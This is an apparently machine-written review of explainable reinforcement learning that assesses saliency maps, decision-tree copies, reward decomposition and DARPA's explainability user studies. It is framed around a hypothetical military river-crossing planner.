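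Agents that keep a search tree come closer to providing a justification for their choices. The tree records the moves the agent considers, the opponent's replies and the resulting states. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave a small group of AI experts and developers the trees of an agent that played a real-time strategy game. The group found significant flaws in individual steps, even though the whole tree can be too complex to understand.

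The trees are large. *Beyond Value* (2022) examines a single lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions, which the developers searched by writing rules. For example, they found predictions in which a base's health rose, which cannot happen in that game. An officer could likewise search a planning system's predictions for tanks crossing the marsh at road speed. But a learned function still scores the predicted positions, so even a tree that passes every check contains scores nobody has explained. Planners such as CADET, whose steps followed doctrine, avoid this problem because they do not learn their rules.

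### What researchers can now read from a policy

Research since 2025 has weakened the claim that learned policies contain no reasons. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Simple classifiers could predict from its network's activity where it would move and which way it would push each box. These internal plans changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

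The researchers then altered that activity to make the agent take a longer route. At the most responsive layer, this worked in 98.8 percent of tests on the agent's own path and 80.6 percent of tests on a box's path, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random alterations of similar size. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because changing the plan changed the behavior. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the method a Sokoban network uses, which extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals until they fit.

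Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tried the kind of test that had failed in Amidar. They changed one thing at a time in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and the agent's responses mostly made sense. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6 percent of tests the agent gave its highest value to the state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe. Crafter generates a new map for every game, which may be why this agent learned rules instead of a fixed sequence of actions. Witty and colleagues had also found that more varied starting positions helped more than longer training.

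Naderi and colleagues also explained why the agent ended 69 percent of its games by walking into lava. It lost 0.1 points each time it lost health but none for dying in lava, so once it had collected most of the rewards, it did better by dying. An officer could understand that explanation and act on it. Adding a 2-point penalty for death ended the behavior.

These are small worlds, and Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether agents learn to plan in general. The researchers also had to guess which concepts to look for. If the brigade's system recommends the southern site because enemy guns cover the northern one, the staff wouldn't think to test the network for this reason unless they already suspected it. Sparse autoencoders, which pick out recurring patterns in a network's activity, may reduce the guesswork. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used them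 to recover the strategy of an agent that learns a hidden rule for sorting shapes into buckets, but that agent had to choose between only two rules.

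## Can explanations added after training be relied on?

The staff at the river could get an explanation of the policy's choice without reading its network by using a post-hoc method, which produces explanations after training. Many of these methods only feed altered inputs to the policy and record how its outputs change, so an army could use them even if the contractor kept the network's details secret. But the explanation and the decision come from different processes, and a wrong explanation may look just like a right one.

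### Bright patches on a map

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output. For the southern crossing, the staff might see their own map with a bright patch over the enemy artillery in the north. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make such maps by blurring one small patch of the image at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changes:

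I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the current image and A is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is strongest at the point (i, j) and fades to 0 around it, so I′ is the current image blurred only near that point. π(I) is the list of scores the network gives the available actions before it turns them into probabilities. The double bars and the square mean that the program squares the change in each score and adds up the results. It repeats this across the image and makes the points with the highest S brightest.

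Suppose the policy scores the southern site at 2.0 and the northern site at 1.4. Blurring the artillery changes the scores to 1.5 and 1.9, so the policy now prefers the north, and S is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Blurring a supply depot raises both scores by 0.5. S is again 0.25, although the policy still prefers the south by 0.6. Both places would be equally bright on the map, so an officer couldn't tell which one affected the choice.

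The map also doesn't show why a patch is bright. Greydanus and colleagues found that the map for their Pong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable movements with a precise series of actions. They may be right, but the agent could instead have remembered where the ball was, because it had a memory of earlier frames and the formula blurs only the latest one.

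### Checking the stories by changing the game

Researchers rarely test the conclusions they draw from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of an agent's behavior. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. The other 43 were untested. They could still be true, but some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in a submarine game shot a diver because it mistook the diver for an enemy.

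Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They trained agents on the Atari games Breakout and Amidar and used versions of the games that let them change the situation itself, for example by moving an enemy. This produces a normal picture of a different situation, whereas blurring an image can produce a picture the game could never show, and a network's response to such a picture may mean little.

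In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the team shifted the bricks and tunnel sideways. On the map, the tunnel became dimmer when moved left and brighter when moved right, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen, so the map was poor evidence that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel.

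In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The team hypothesized that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, they reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in every case, so it did depend on the score somehow. But the score's brightness followed nearly the same course each time, however badly the agent played. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from −0.10 to 0.29 across three types of saliency map.

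The third claim was that the agent watched for nearby enemies to avoid them. On maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method, enemies tended to be brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the team moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. This fits what Druce and colleagues found with a different Amidar agent, which seemed to dodge enemies but had memorized its moves.

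The team studied agents trained with one algorithm on two predictable games, and picked behavior that looked atypical, interesting or popular. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how many of the 43 untested claims are false. The results do show that a reasonable person can form a sensible explanation from a saliency map and be wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to come up with hypotheses, not as explanations.

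### Scoring faithfulness automatically

Tests like these need a simulator that researchers can alter and a person to think of each change. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) instead applied two automatic measures to five ways of making saliency maps, using 1,000 situations from each of four Atari games. They argue that user studies alone may only measure how convincing the maps look.

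For the first measure, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer that outputs the action values. Randomizing that layer changes how the network decides, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed relatively little at this step, mainly because their formula counts changes in every action's score, as in the river example. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on what the network had learned.

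For the second measure, they hid the whole image and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that were brightest on the map. If a map correctly identifies what matters, the network's score for its original action should recover quickly. A map of random numbers served as the baseline.

No method did well on every version of this test. In one version, the researchers hid the pixels with random noise and measured how much the chosen action added to the value of the situation itself. The random maps beat every method in two of the four games. Retuned versions of two methods beat the random maps in that version, but they did about as badly as the random maps when the researchers hid the pixels with black instead. A method's faithfulness score therefore depends partly on how the tester hides the pixels.

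Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report that the field has no standard definition of explainability or way to evaluate it, and that many papers treat it as a subjective impression. A vendor who promises the army a "faithful" explanation could therefore mean almost anything unless the contract specifies how faithfulness will be tested.

### A copy that agrees 99 percent of the time

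Another approach is to read a simpler copy of the policy, usually a decision tree, in which a series of questions such as "Is the enemy artillery within range of the northern site?" leads to an action. An officer can follow a path through the tree without knowing about neural networks.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents a method of this kind called VIPER. The program runs the network in the game, records its action in each situation and trains a tree on these records. When the tree then plays, its mistakes lead to new situations, so the program adds the action the network would take in each one to the records and trains another tree. For Atari Pong, the researchers repeated this 80 times and got a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly. But the tree worked from seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, while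 the network worked from pixels. The tree could therefore describe when the paddle moved up, but not which pixels the network's choice depended on.

The overall rate of agreement with the original is the obvious measure of such a copy, but it can hide frequent errors in one kind of decision. Suppose a tree matches the brigade's policy in 990 of 1,000 decisions, and 20 of the 1,000 are river crossings. If all ten mismatches are at crossings, the tree is wrong at half the crossings, and its 99 percent agreement comes mostly from routine moves along roads.

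Bastani and colleagues prove that a copy of a policy can lose the entire reward by differing from the original in a single decision. Their example is a corridor with a large reward down a side passage, where the best policy earns 99 points within a limit of 99 steps. One copy matches this policy except at the turn into the side passage, which it walks past, and earns 0. Another copy walks the opposite way and disagrees with the best policy at nearly every step, but earns more than 98 points from a different reward at the other end. Someone who chose between the copies by how often they agree with the best policy would pick the one that earns 0.

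To address this, VIPER weights each situation by the gap between the values of its best and worst actions, so the tree concentrates on situations where the choice matters most. Bastani and colleagues' Pong trees were about a tenth the size of those from an unweighted method that scored equally well. But the gap is calculated from the network's own values. If the brigade's only options are the two sites, the crossing has a weight of 0.61 − 0.58 = 0.03, and the tree is barely penalized for getting it wrong. The weighting protects against mistakes that are serious according to the policy's values, and training without mud gave the policy no basis for rating this one as serious.

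The copy can also have faults that the original lacks. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree copied from a neural network scored perfectly in 50 test games. A program that checks every possible case then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that case correctly, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it failed in others. They corrected the tree and proved that it would never lose.

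That proof is the best argument for trees, but it only helps if an army uses the tree itself to choose crossings. The army would then have a faithful explanation of every choice. If it used the network instead and showed its officers the tree, the proof would guarantee nothing about the network.

### Splitting 0.61 and 0.58 into parts

Reward decomposition can show what makes up the southern site's 0.03 advantage, although it requires preparation before training. The designers divide the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate value for each type c:

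Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a user study, gives damage to enemies and damage to allies as examples of types in a strategy game. With invented numbers, the brigade's display might look like this:

| Part of the value | South | North | South minus north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the junction | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
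| Enemy losses | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Own losses | −0.14 | −0.26 | +0.12 |
| Time taken | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.61** | **0.58** | **+0.03** |

The policy predicts that the southern crossing would be slower and slightly less effective, but that the brigade would lose much less. An officer can argue with that trade-off, because the northern site may be the better choice if speed matters more tonight than the designers assumed.

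Real systems can have many more types, so Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The southern site's disadvantages add up to 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.09. Its advantage in own losses, 0.12, is enough to outweigh them, so the short explanation is "lower losses". Their method would also list the largest disadvantage, time, to show the staff what they are giving up.

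Reward settings alone aren't enough to predict what an agent will concentrate on. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a Pac-Man agent 1 point for an ordinary pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent still concentrated on pills because the maze contains so many of them.

However, the parts can be wrong even when they add up to the right total. One training method, the Hierarchical Reward Architecture (HRA), corrects each part toward

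r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

which assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this in a grid game with gold and treasure. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The gold part assumed that the agent would go on to collect gold, and the treasure part assumed that it would still take the treasure. In the same way, the brigade's "own losses" might assume that it digs in on the far bank, while "seizing the junction" assumes that it attacks at once.

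Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule:

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here a⁺ is the next action with the highest total, so every part describes the same future. The parts provably reach the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. In the grid game, a neural-network version came very close to those values.

Septon and colleagues consider reward decomposition more faithful than saliency maps because the parts belong to the decision process itself, but they trained their agents with HRA. An HRA agent chooses by adding up its parts, so the display shows what produced the choice. The displayed values may still be poor forecasts, and a commander who sees −0.14 for own losses will probably read it as a forecast.

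A correctly calculated table can also hide errors in the simulator. If the simulator treats marsh as road, the −0.14 omits every vehicle that would get stuck there, yet the table still adds up. The table also doesn't explain why losses would be lower in the south. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that people would need further explanation before they could act on such a display.

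*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to find the types of reward in the reward function's code and rewrite the code to report them separately. It also splits a value by time, which would show the staff that −0.02 of the southern site's value comes from the first step and 0.63 from later ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 10 works that explain actions by the rewards an agent expects and 16 that use the situations it expects. A commander might well prefer the second approach, since a prediction that the brigade will be at the junction by 8 a.m. is easier to question than a number.

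### Causal graphs and altered situations

Some methods are meant to answer "Why not the northern site?" directly. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts with a graph, drawn by people, of what affects what. The graph for StarCraft II connects nine quantities, such as barracks and destroyed enemy units, through four actions. While the agent trains, a program learns from the agent's experience how much each action changes each quantity. To explain why the agent didn't build barracks, the program compares the path from barracks to victory with the path from the action the agent took. The resulting explanation is that a supply depot was more desirable because more depots help destroy more enemy units and buildings.

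The brigade's version might give the answer that crossing in the south saves tanks, which the brigade needs to take the junction. But the program can only use connections that somebody drew. If no line runs from soft ground to lost vehicles, mud will never appear in an answer. The program also learns the effects of actions in the game without examining the policy's internal workings, so its answer is a good reason for the action but not necessarily what led the policy to choose it.

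Madumal and colleagues checked the models by using them to predict the agent's next action. With the best of three methods of fitting the equations, the predictions were right about 95 percent of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57 to 86 percent in five simpler tasks. In a study of 120 people, those who saw the short causal explanations predicted the StarCraft agent's actions better than those who saw none, but they did not trust the agent significantly more.

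Another approach uses counterfactual states, which are altered game states that make the agent act differently. Atrey and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Matthew Olson and others that generates these states with a neural network. The staff would see a second map, perhaps with the enemy guns moved south, on which the policy prefers the northern site. They could easily confirm that preference by running the policy on the new map.

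The staff would have to try several gun positions, not just one altered map, before concluding that artillery was the reason for the policy's choice. Moving the guns may have changed the choice, but so might a slight shift in the riverbank that no officer would consider important. The altered map could also show a situation that can't occur.

### Highlights from simulated battles

A summary shows how the policy behaves across many battles instead of explaining one decision. Nobody has time to watch 2,000 simulated crossings, so a program picks the moments that seem most informative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, found that people judged agents' abilities better from such summaries than from baseline summaries. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, searched an agent's history for several kinds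 of notable behavior.

HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of a situation as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

or the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. This is in effect the weight that VIPER uses, and it has the same weakness. The choice between the two crossing sites scores only 0.03, so the program would probably leave it out. It would also leave out tanks driving into the marsh if the policy thinks that every route there is as good as a road. The summary shows the moments that the policy's values mark as important, and a commander most needs to see the ones where those values are wrong.

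Important moments can also be unrepresentative. Huber and colleagues needed ten situations to represent 1,000 when they tuned their saliency maps. Those chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS did worse than random ones, but they did best when the program made sure they were very different from each other. An officer who watches a summary should probably see some random battles too.

### Do these methods confuse correlation with cause?

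By 2026, some researchers had rejected post-hoc explanation as a basis for trust. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that if a second model fully matched the original, the original would no longer be a black box, so any model used to explain a black box is either unfaithful or faithful to an unknown degree. This is a strong objection to presenting a decision tree as the policy's reasoning, but a weaker one to a narrow claim such as "The policy would go north if the guns were here." That claim can be exactly right about one decision without describing anything else, and the staff can test it.

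Another criticism is that the field mistakes correlation for cause. In Amidar, for example, the enemies' brightness was related to their distance in ordinary play, but not consistently when the researchers moved them. Interventions like this can show what causes the agent's behavior.

Explanations added after training can't show that the agent is right about the world. Afroogh and colleagues point out that "explanation" in this field generally means an account of how a model works, while a scientific explanation connects a prediction to causes in the world. If the designers of the brigade's simulator usually placed enemy guns near paved roads, the policy would learn to associate marshes with light losses, and a perfectly faithful explanation would show that the marsh raised the southern site's value. An officer could easily conclude that the marsh protects the brigade, but it would do nothing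 against an enemy who had moved guns to cover it.

### Finding faults with imperfect explanations

The best reply to these criticisms is that an explanation can reveal a fault without being fully faithful. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by planting a fault. They added a few pixels at the top of the screen that gave away an expert's most likely move, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. All the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games. This is better evidence than most because the researchers knew in advance what the maps should show.

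The maps also helped researchers find a fault that nobody had planted. A Ms. Pac-Man agent kept failing to avoid ghosts, and its saliency map showed that it wasn't tracking them. The researchers then looked at the rewards and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for this kind of debugging, but object to using them to win users' trust.

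The same method might reveal the brigade's mud problem. If the policy treats marsh as road, blurring the marsh would hardly change the scores, so that part of the map would stay dark. An engineer who expected the ground to matter could notice this, add mud to the simulator and check whether the policy still chose the southern site. A team testing the system months before the operation could realistically do this. A commander with a few hours until dawn would see the same dark patch but would probably focus on the bright one next to it, over the enemy artillery.

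## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program try, and what did it find?

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program studied the people who read explanations as well as the methods that produce them, because an explanation can reflect a decision accurately without helping the reader act on it. DARPA planned the program in 2015 and 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies.

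### Six questions and two test problems

DARPA started with what a user would want to know. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective research teams, listed six questions: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it. The intended user was someone who depends on the system's decisions, not the engineer who built it.

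The program had two test problems. In data analysis, a system searches large amounts of video, images and text and recommends items of interest, and an intelligence analyst decides which ones to report. In autonomy, an agent is trained by reinforcement learning to carry out simulated missions, such as flying a drone. It explains its behavior after each mission, and an operator decides which future missions to give it. The autonomy problem is closer to the brigade's, but the operator learns about the agent between missions, while the brigade commander must accept or reject one plan before dawn.

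DARPA chose 11 technical teams. Gunning and Aha report that five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy, and three on both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

The program assumed that the most accurate learning methods are the hardest to explain. Gunning's briefing illustrated this with a chart that put deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. The briefing labels the chart's explainability scale "notional," so the positions reflected a common belief, not measurements. DARPA hoped to improve accuracy and explainability together. Some teams changed deep networks to learn features people can understand, others trained models whose structure people can follow, and others built explainable copies of existing models.

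The US Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Its plan compared people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and included a standard system that couldn't explain itself. The measures were satisfaction with the explanation, task performance, appropriate trust, and the user's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works. Researchers often test a mental model by asking people to predict what the system will do next. Measuring these separately is useful because an officer could find an explanation of the southern crossing clear and still be unable to predict when the policy will send tanks into a marsh.

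### The program's own verdict

DARPA had planned to give every developer common test problems in the second phase, but decided it would learn more by trying many approaches on many problems. That was a sensible way to explore a new field, but it made the results hard to compare. For example, if a saliency map helped people label photographs and a table of rewards helped them understand a strategy game, those results wouldn't show which would help more with a military plan. The Naval Research Laboratory instead scored how well each team had designed its user study.

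The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computer model to predict how well an explanation would work. It produced useful descriptions of how people respond to explanations, but not the model, so developers still have to test each explanation on people to find out whether it helps.

About 1,900 of the 12,700 participants had a researcher guiding them through the experiment. The other 85 percent worked unsupervised, for example through the online service Amazon Mechanical Turk. Even this many participants provide little evidence of how a trained staff would use an explanation.

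The program's managers and the head of its evaluation team concluded in 2021 that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also found evidence against the program's assumption of a trade-off between performance and explainability. Training a system to produce explanations gives it more information to learn from, which can improve its performance, although they didn't expect this in every case. Reward decomposition, for example, which splits a predicted value into parts, can both improve performance and explain decisions. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, researchers used it to speed up learning before anyone used it for explanation.

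Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that letting users give a system advice increased their trust beyond what explanations achieved. For the brigade, this might mean telling the planner that tanks can't cross the marsh and getting a revised plan. If the advice is right, that could be more useful than a better explanation of the original plan.

### 124 people and four kinds of explanation

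A team at Oregon State University ran some of the program's most informative studies of reinforcement learning. They built a simple strategy game for the first study, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The game's agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies.

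The researchers recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and divided them into four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the predicted reward of each type, and one saw both. Everyone watched the agent make the same 14 decisions. Before each decision, they predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, and then they saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

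People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw no explanation, but neither kind alone produced a significant improvement.

The two kinds of explanation also helped people notice different things. The agent predicted penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while still making some random moves, which occasionally hit allies, and its predictions still included those accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, and ten of them had seen saliency maps.

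The prediction results were less encouraging. For four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little to explain. When the agent did something counterintuitive, none of the four groups did better than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. In one case, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally from a tank, and 77 percent of people predicted incorrectly. Nobody's predictions improved as the session went on.

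This result is discouraging for the river crossing, because the southern site is a counterintuitive choice, the kind the staff would most want help with. However, participants had to predict each move before seeing its explanation, so the study shows only that explanations of earlier decisions didn't prepare people for surprises. It didn't test whether explaining the surprising decision itself would have helped them judge it.

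More information also had drawbacks. In three of the decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations used a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, calls the combined explanation "far from a panacea" because of the mental effort it required.

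### Showing what the agent expects

The Oregon State researchers wondered whether people had trouble forming a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no model of the game. They built a new agent that plans ahead with a search tree. It played a version of StarCraft II in which each side chooses what to buy every 30 seconds and the troops then fight on their own.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with and without the tree. Both groups saw the same agent, but one group could not see its predictions of the future, so any difference came from the display rather than the agent's decisions.

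In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, a summary of the team's research, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues count the statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations. The 11 people who saw the tree made 48 such statements, and the 11 who didn't made 20. Ten of the people with the tree made at least one, compared with five of those without it.

The study was small, and we can't tell from a count of statements how many were correct. But a plausible reason for the difference is that players could check the tree's predictions against the rules and against what happened next.

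### Borrowing a review method from the Army

Participants had to understand the agent and also work out for themselves how to use its explanations. To address this, the team borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the mid-1970s. In these reviews, a unit that has finished a training exercise discusses what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to improve.

In the adapted version, After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a single reviewer goes through an agent's decisions. For each decision, the reviewer first says what should happen. This is meant to make reviewers think about the right action before they see the agent's choice, so that they don't just go along with it. The reviewer then watches the agent, describes what it did, and suggests why. After seeing the agent's explanation, the reviewer says what the agent should change. In an early version, the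 researchers also asked whether the reviewer would let the agent make such decisions for them.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but had no training in AI. Participants watched the agent lose a game and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points. The explanations they saw contained ten known faults. For example, the agent predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. It also gave itself more than a 99 percent chance of winning if it bought one marine and a 0.1 percent chance if it bought two. The faults came from the agent's own mistakes, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in early trials had rarely spotted them.

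Both groups saw the same explanations. One group followed AAR/AI, and the other searched in whatever way it liked.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without AAR/AI (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

Recall is the share of the ten faults that a person found, with partial credit for incomplete answers. People using AAR/AI found the equivalent of 2.3 faults, and the others found 0.8. Precision is the number of faults found divided by the number of problems reported, so it falls when someone reports a false problem or the same fault twice. Both measures were higher for people using AAR/AI, even though reporting more problems would normally be expected to lower precision.

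Khanna and colleagues also say that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any given fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The average share of faults found was roughly three times as high with AAR/AI.

It isn't clear which part of the method helped. People using AAR/AI answered more questions, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one part of the explanation before starting another. They also spent significantly more time on the task. In AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), Alan Fern, one of the researchers, says that reviewers' success varied widely when they could explore the agent however they liked, which is another reason to think that structure matters.

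An army could adopt AAR/AI fairly easily because its officers already know the after-action review it is based on. But people using the method still missed more than three-quarters of the faults, even with up to 40 minutes for each of the two decisions. Several reviewers together might find more, but the method is better suited to testing a planning system in advance than to checking one plan on the night of a crossing.

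The faults also broke rules that the participants knew. The brigade's staff would find it much harder to catch a wrong prediction about where the enemy will put its artillery, because no rule determines that.

### A helper that failed in a third of the battles

Charles River Analytics led another team in the program, and its first user study shows that a favorable rating can easily mislead. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) describe the study in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Eighteen people watched agents play Amidar, the Atari game in which the team's agent failed after small changes to the board. Some participants also saw how inaccurate the agent's predicted rewards were, how much the situation differed from its training, and how well it would do if the board changed.

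On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without. Average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.60 without. The difference in trust fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), although it is reported as significant in the paper's abstract. People with explanations were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform.

The "acceptance" questions were about the interface, such as whether it was easy to use and would help someone understand the agent. The high score therefore shows that people liked the explanations, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the agent's decisions. The average trust score also can't show whether people trusted the agent more on familiar boards than on unfamiliar ones.

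In the team's final study, which Druce and colleagues describe, people played a StarCraft II map where two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three attackers. The player can command both groups or hand one over to an AI helper. The score depends on how many marines survive and how much damage the base's supply depot takes, so players have a reason to use the helper when it fights well and to take over when it doesn't.

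The researchers deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the waves. In one version, it stopped shooting and walked toward the enemy if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its behavior in recorded games.

After the explanations, people understood the helper better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement from just playing with the helper. People became better at deciding when to use it, and many learned to work around its weakness. For example, if the helper failed when enemies were in the bottom left, people positioned their marines to draw the enemies out of that corner.

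This is better evidence than a trust questionnaire because the researchers measured what people did and knew exactly why the helper failed. However, Druce and colleagues don't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement in the text, and they leave the full results to another publication. Everyone received the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the gain. A planted fault is also unusually easy to explain because someone wrote it as a rule, and the Amidar agent had no such rule for an explanation to reveal.

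### Wrong ideas that survived the explanations

The participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and had strong expectations, because commercial game AI is designed to behave sensibly almost all the time. After a few bad failures, some decided the helper was terrible and were reluctant to use it again, although it worked in about two-thirds of the waves.

Other players described the helper as if it were a person, saying it was "scared of the big enemies" or got overwhelmed. One player credited it with seeking out the biggest opponent and controlling its marines individually, when it was only attacking the nearest enemy. Such descriptions can lead to bad predictions. A player who thinks the helper is afraid of large enemies will take over when one appears, even if the real trigger is an odd number of marines.

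Some participants understood a correct explanation and still rejected it, because no human would fail that way. This may be the program's most important warning for military planning. If a faithful explanation showed that the southern site scored well because the policy treats marsh as road, an officer might dismiss it as a display error, since no trained planner would make that mistake. The staff might then look for a more sophisticated reason and settle on a wrong one.

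The researchers had some success in correcting these ideas, but an experimenter had to lead each participant through the interface, and participants had to read explanations aloud and reflect on what they meant. Clear contrasts between the helper's good and bad behavior also helped. Druce and colleagues had already found that an earlier, more complicated version of the task was too much to explain to a non-expert in about an hour. They suggest that people may do better with a simpler and more predictable AI than with a more capable one they can't understand. For a planning system, that would mean giving up some good plans so that users know when to expect bad ones.

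### What came after the program

The Explainable AI program produced a public collection of code, papers and reports called XAITK. Matt Turek, who became the program's manager in 2019, later described a different approach to trust in another DARPA program, In the Moment. DARPA (2022) introduced In the Moment by noting that two experienced military leaders may choose different tactics in the same situation, and that there is often no single right answer. The newer program investigates whether people will trust a system that makes difficult choices the way a trusted human would.

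For this program, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude measured by a questionnaire. According to DARPA (2023), the software company Kitware and the research institute Parallax were to build the decision-making systems, and the defense contractor CACI would evaluate them.

The first phase concerned medical triage, or deciding whom to treat first. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each participant's priorities, such as how much they favored members of their own unit, and then showed participants decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to different degrees.

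People trusted systems more when the systems decided as they would, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so similarity explained roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looked stronger, as people who had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. In a British trial described by Pathfinder International, researchers asked people whether they would delegate before telling them that the decisions came from AI, so that knowledge could not affect their answers.

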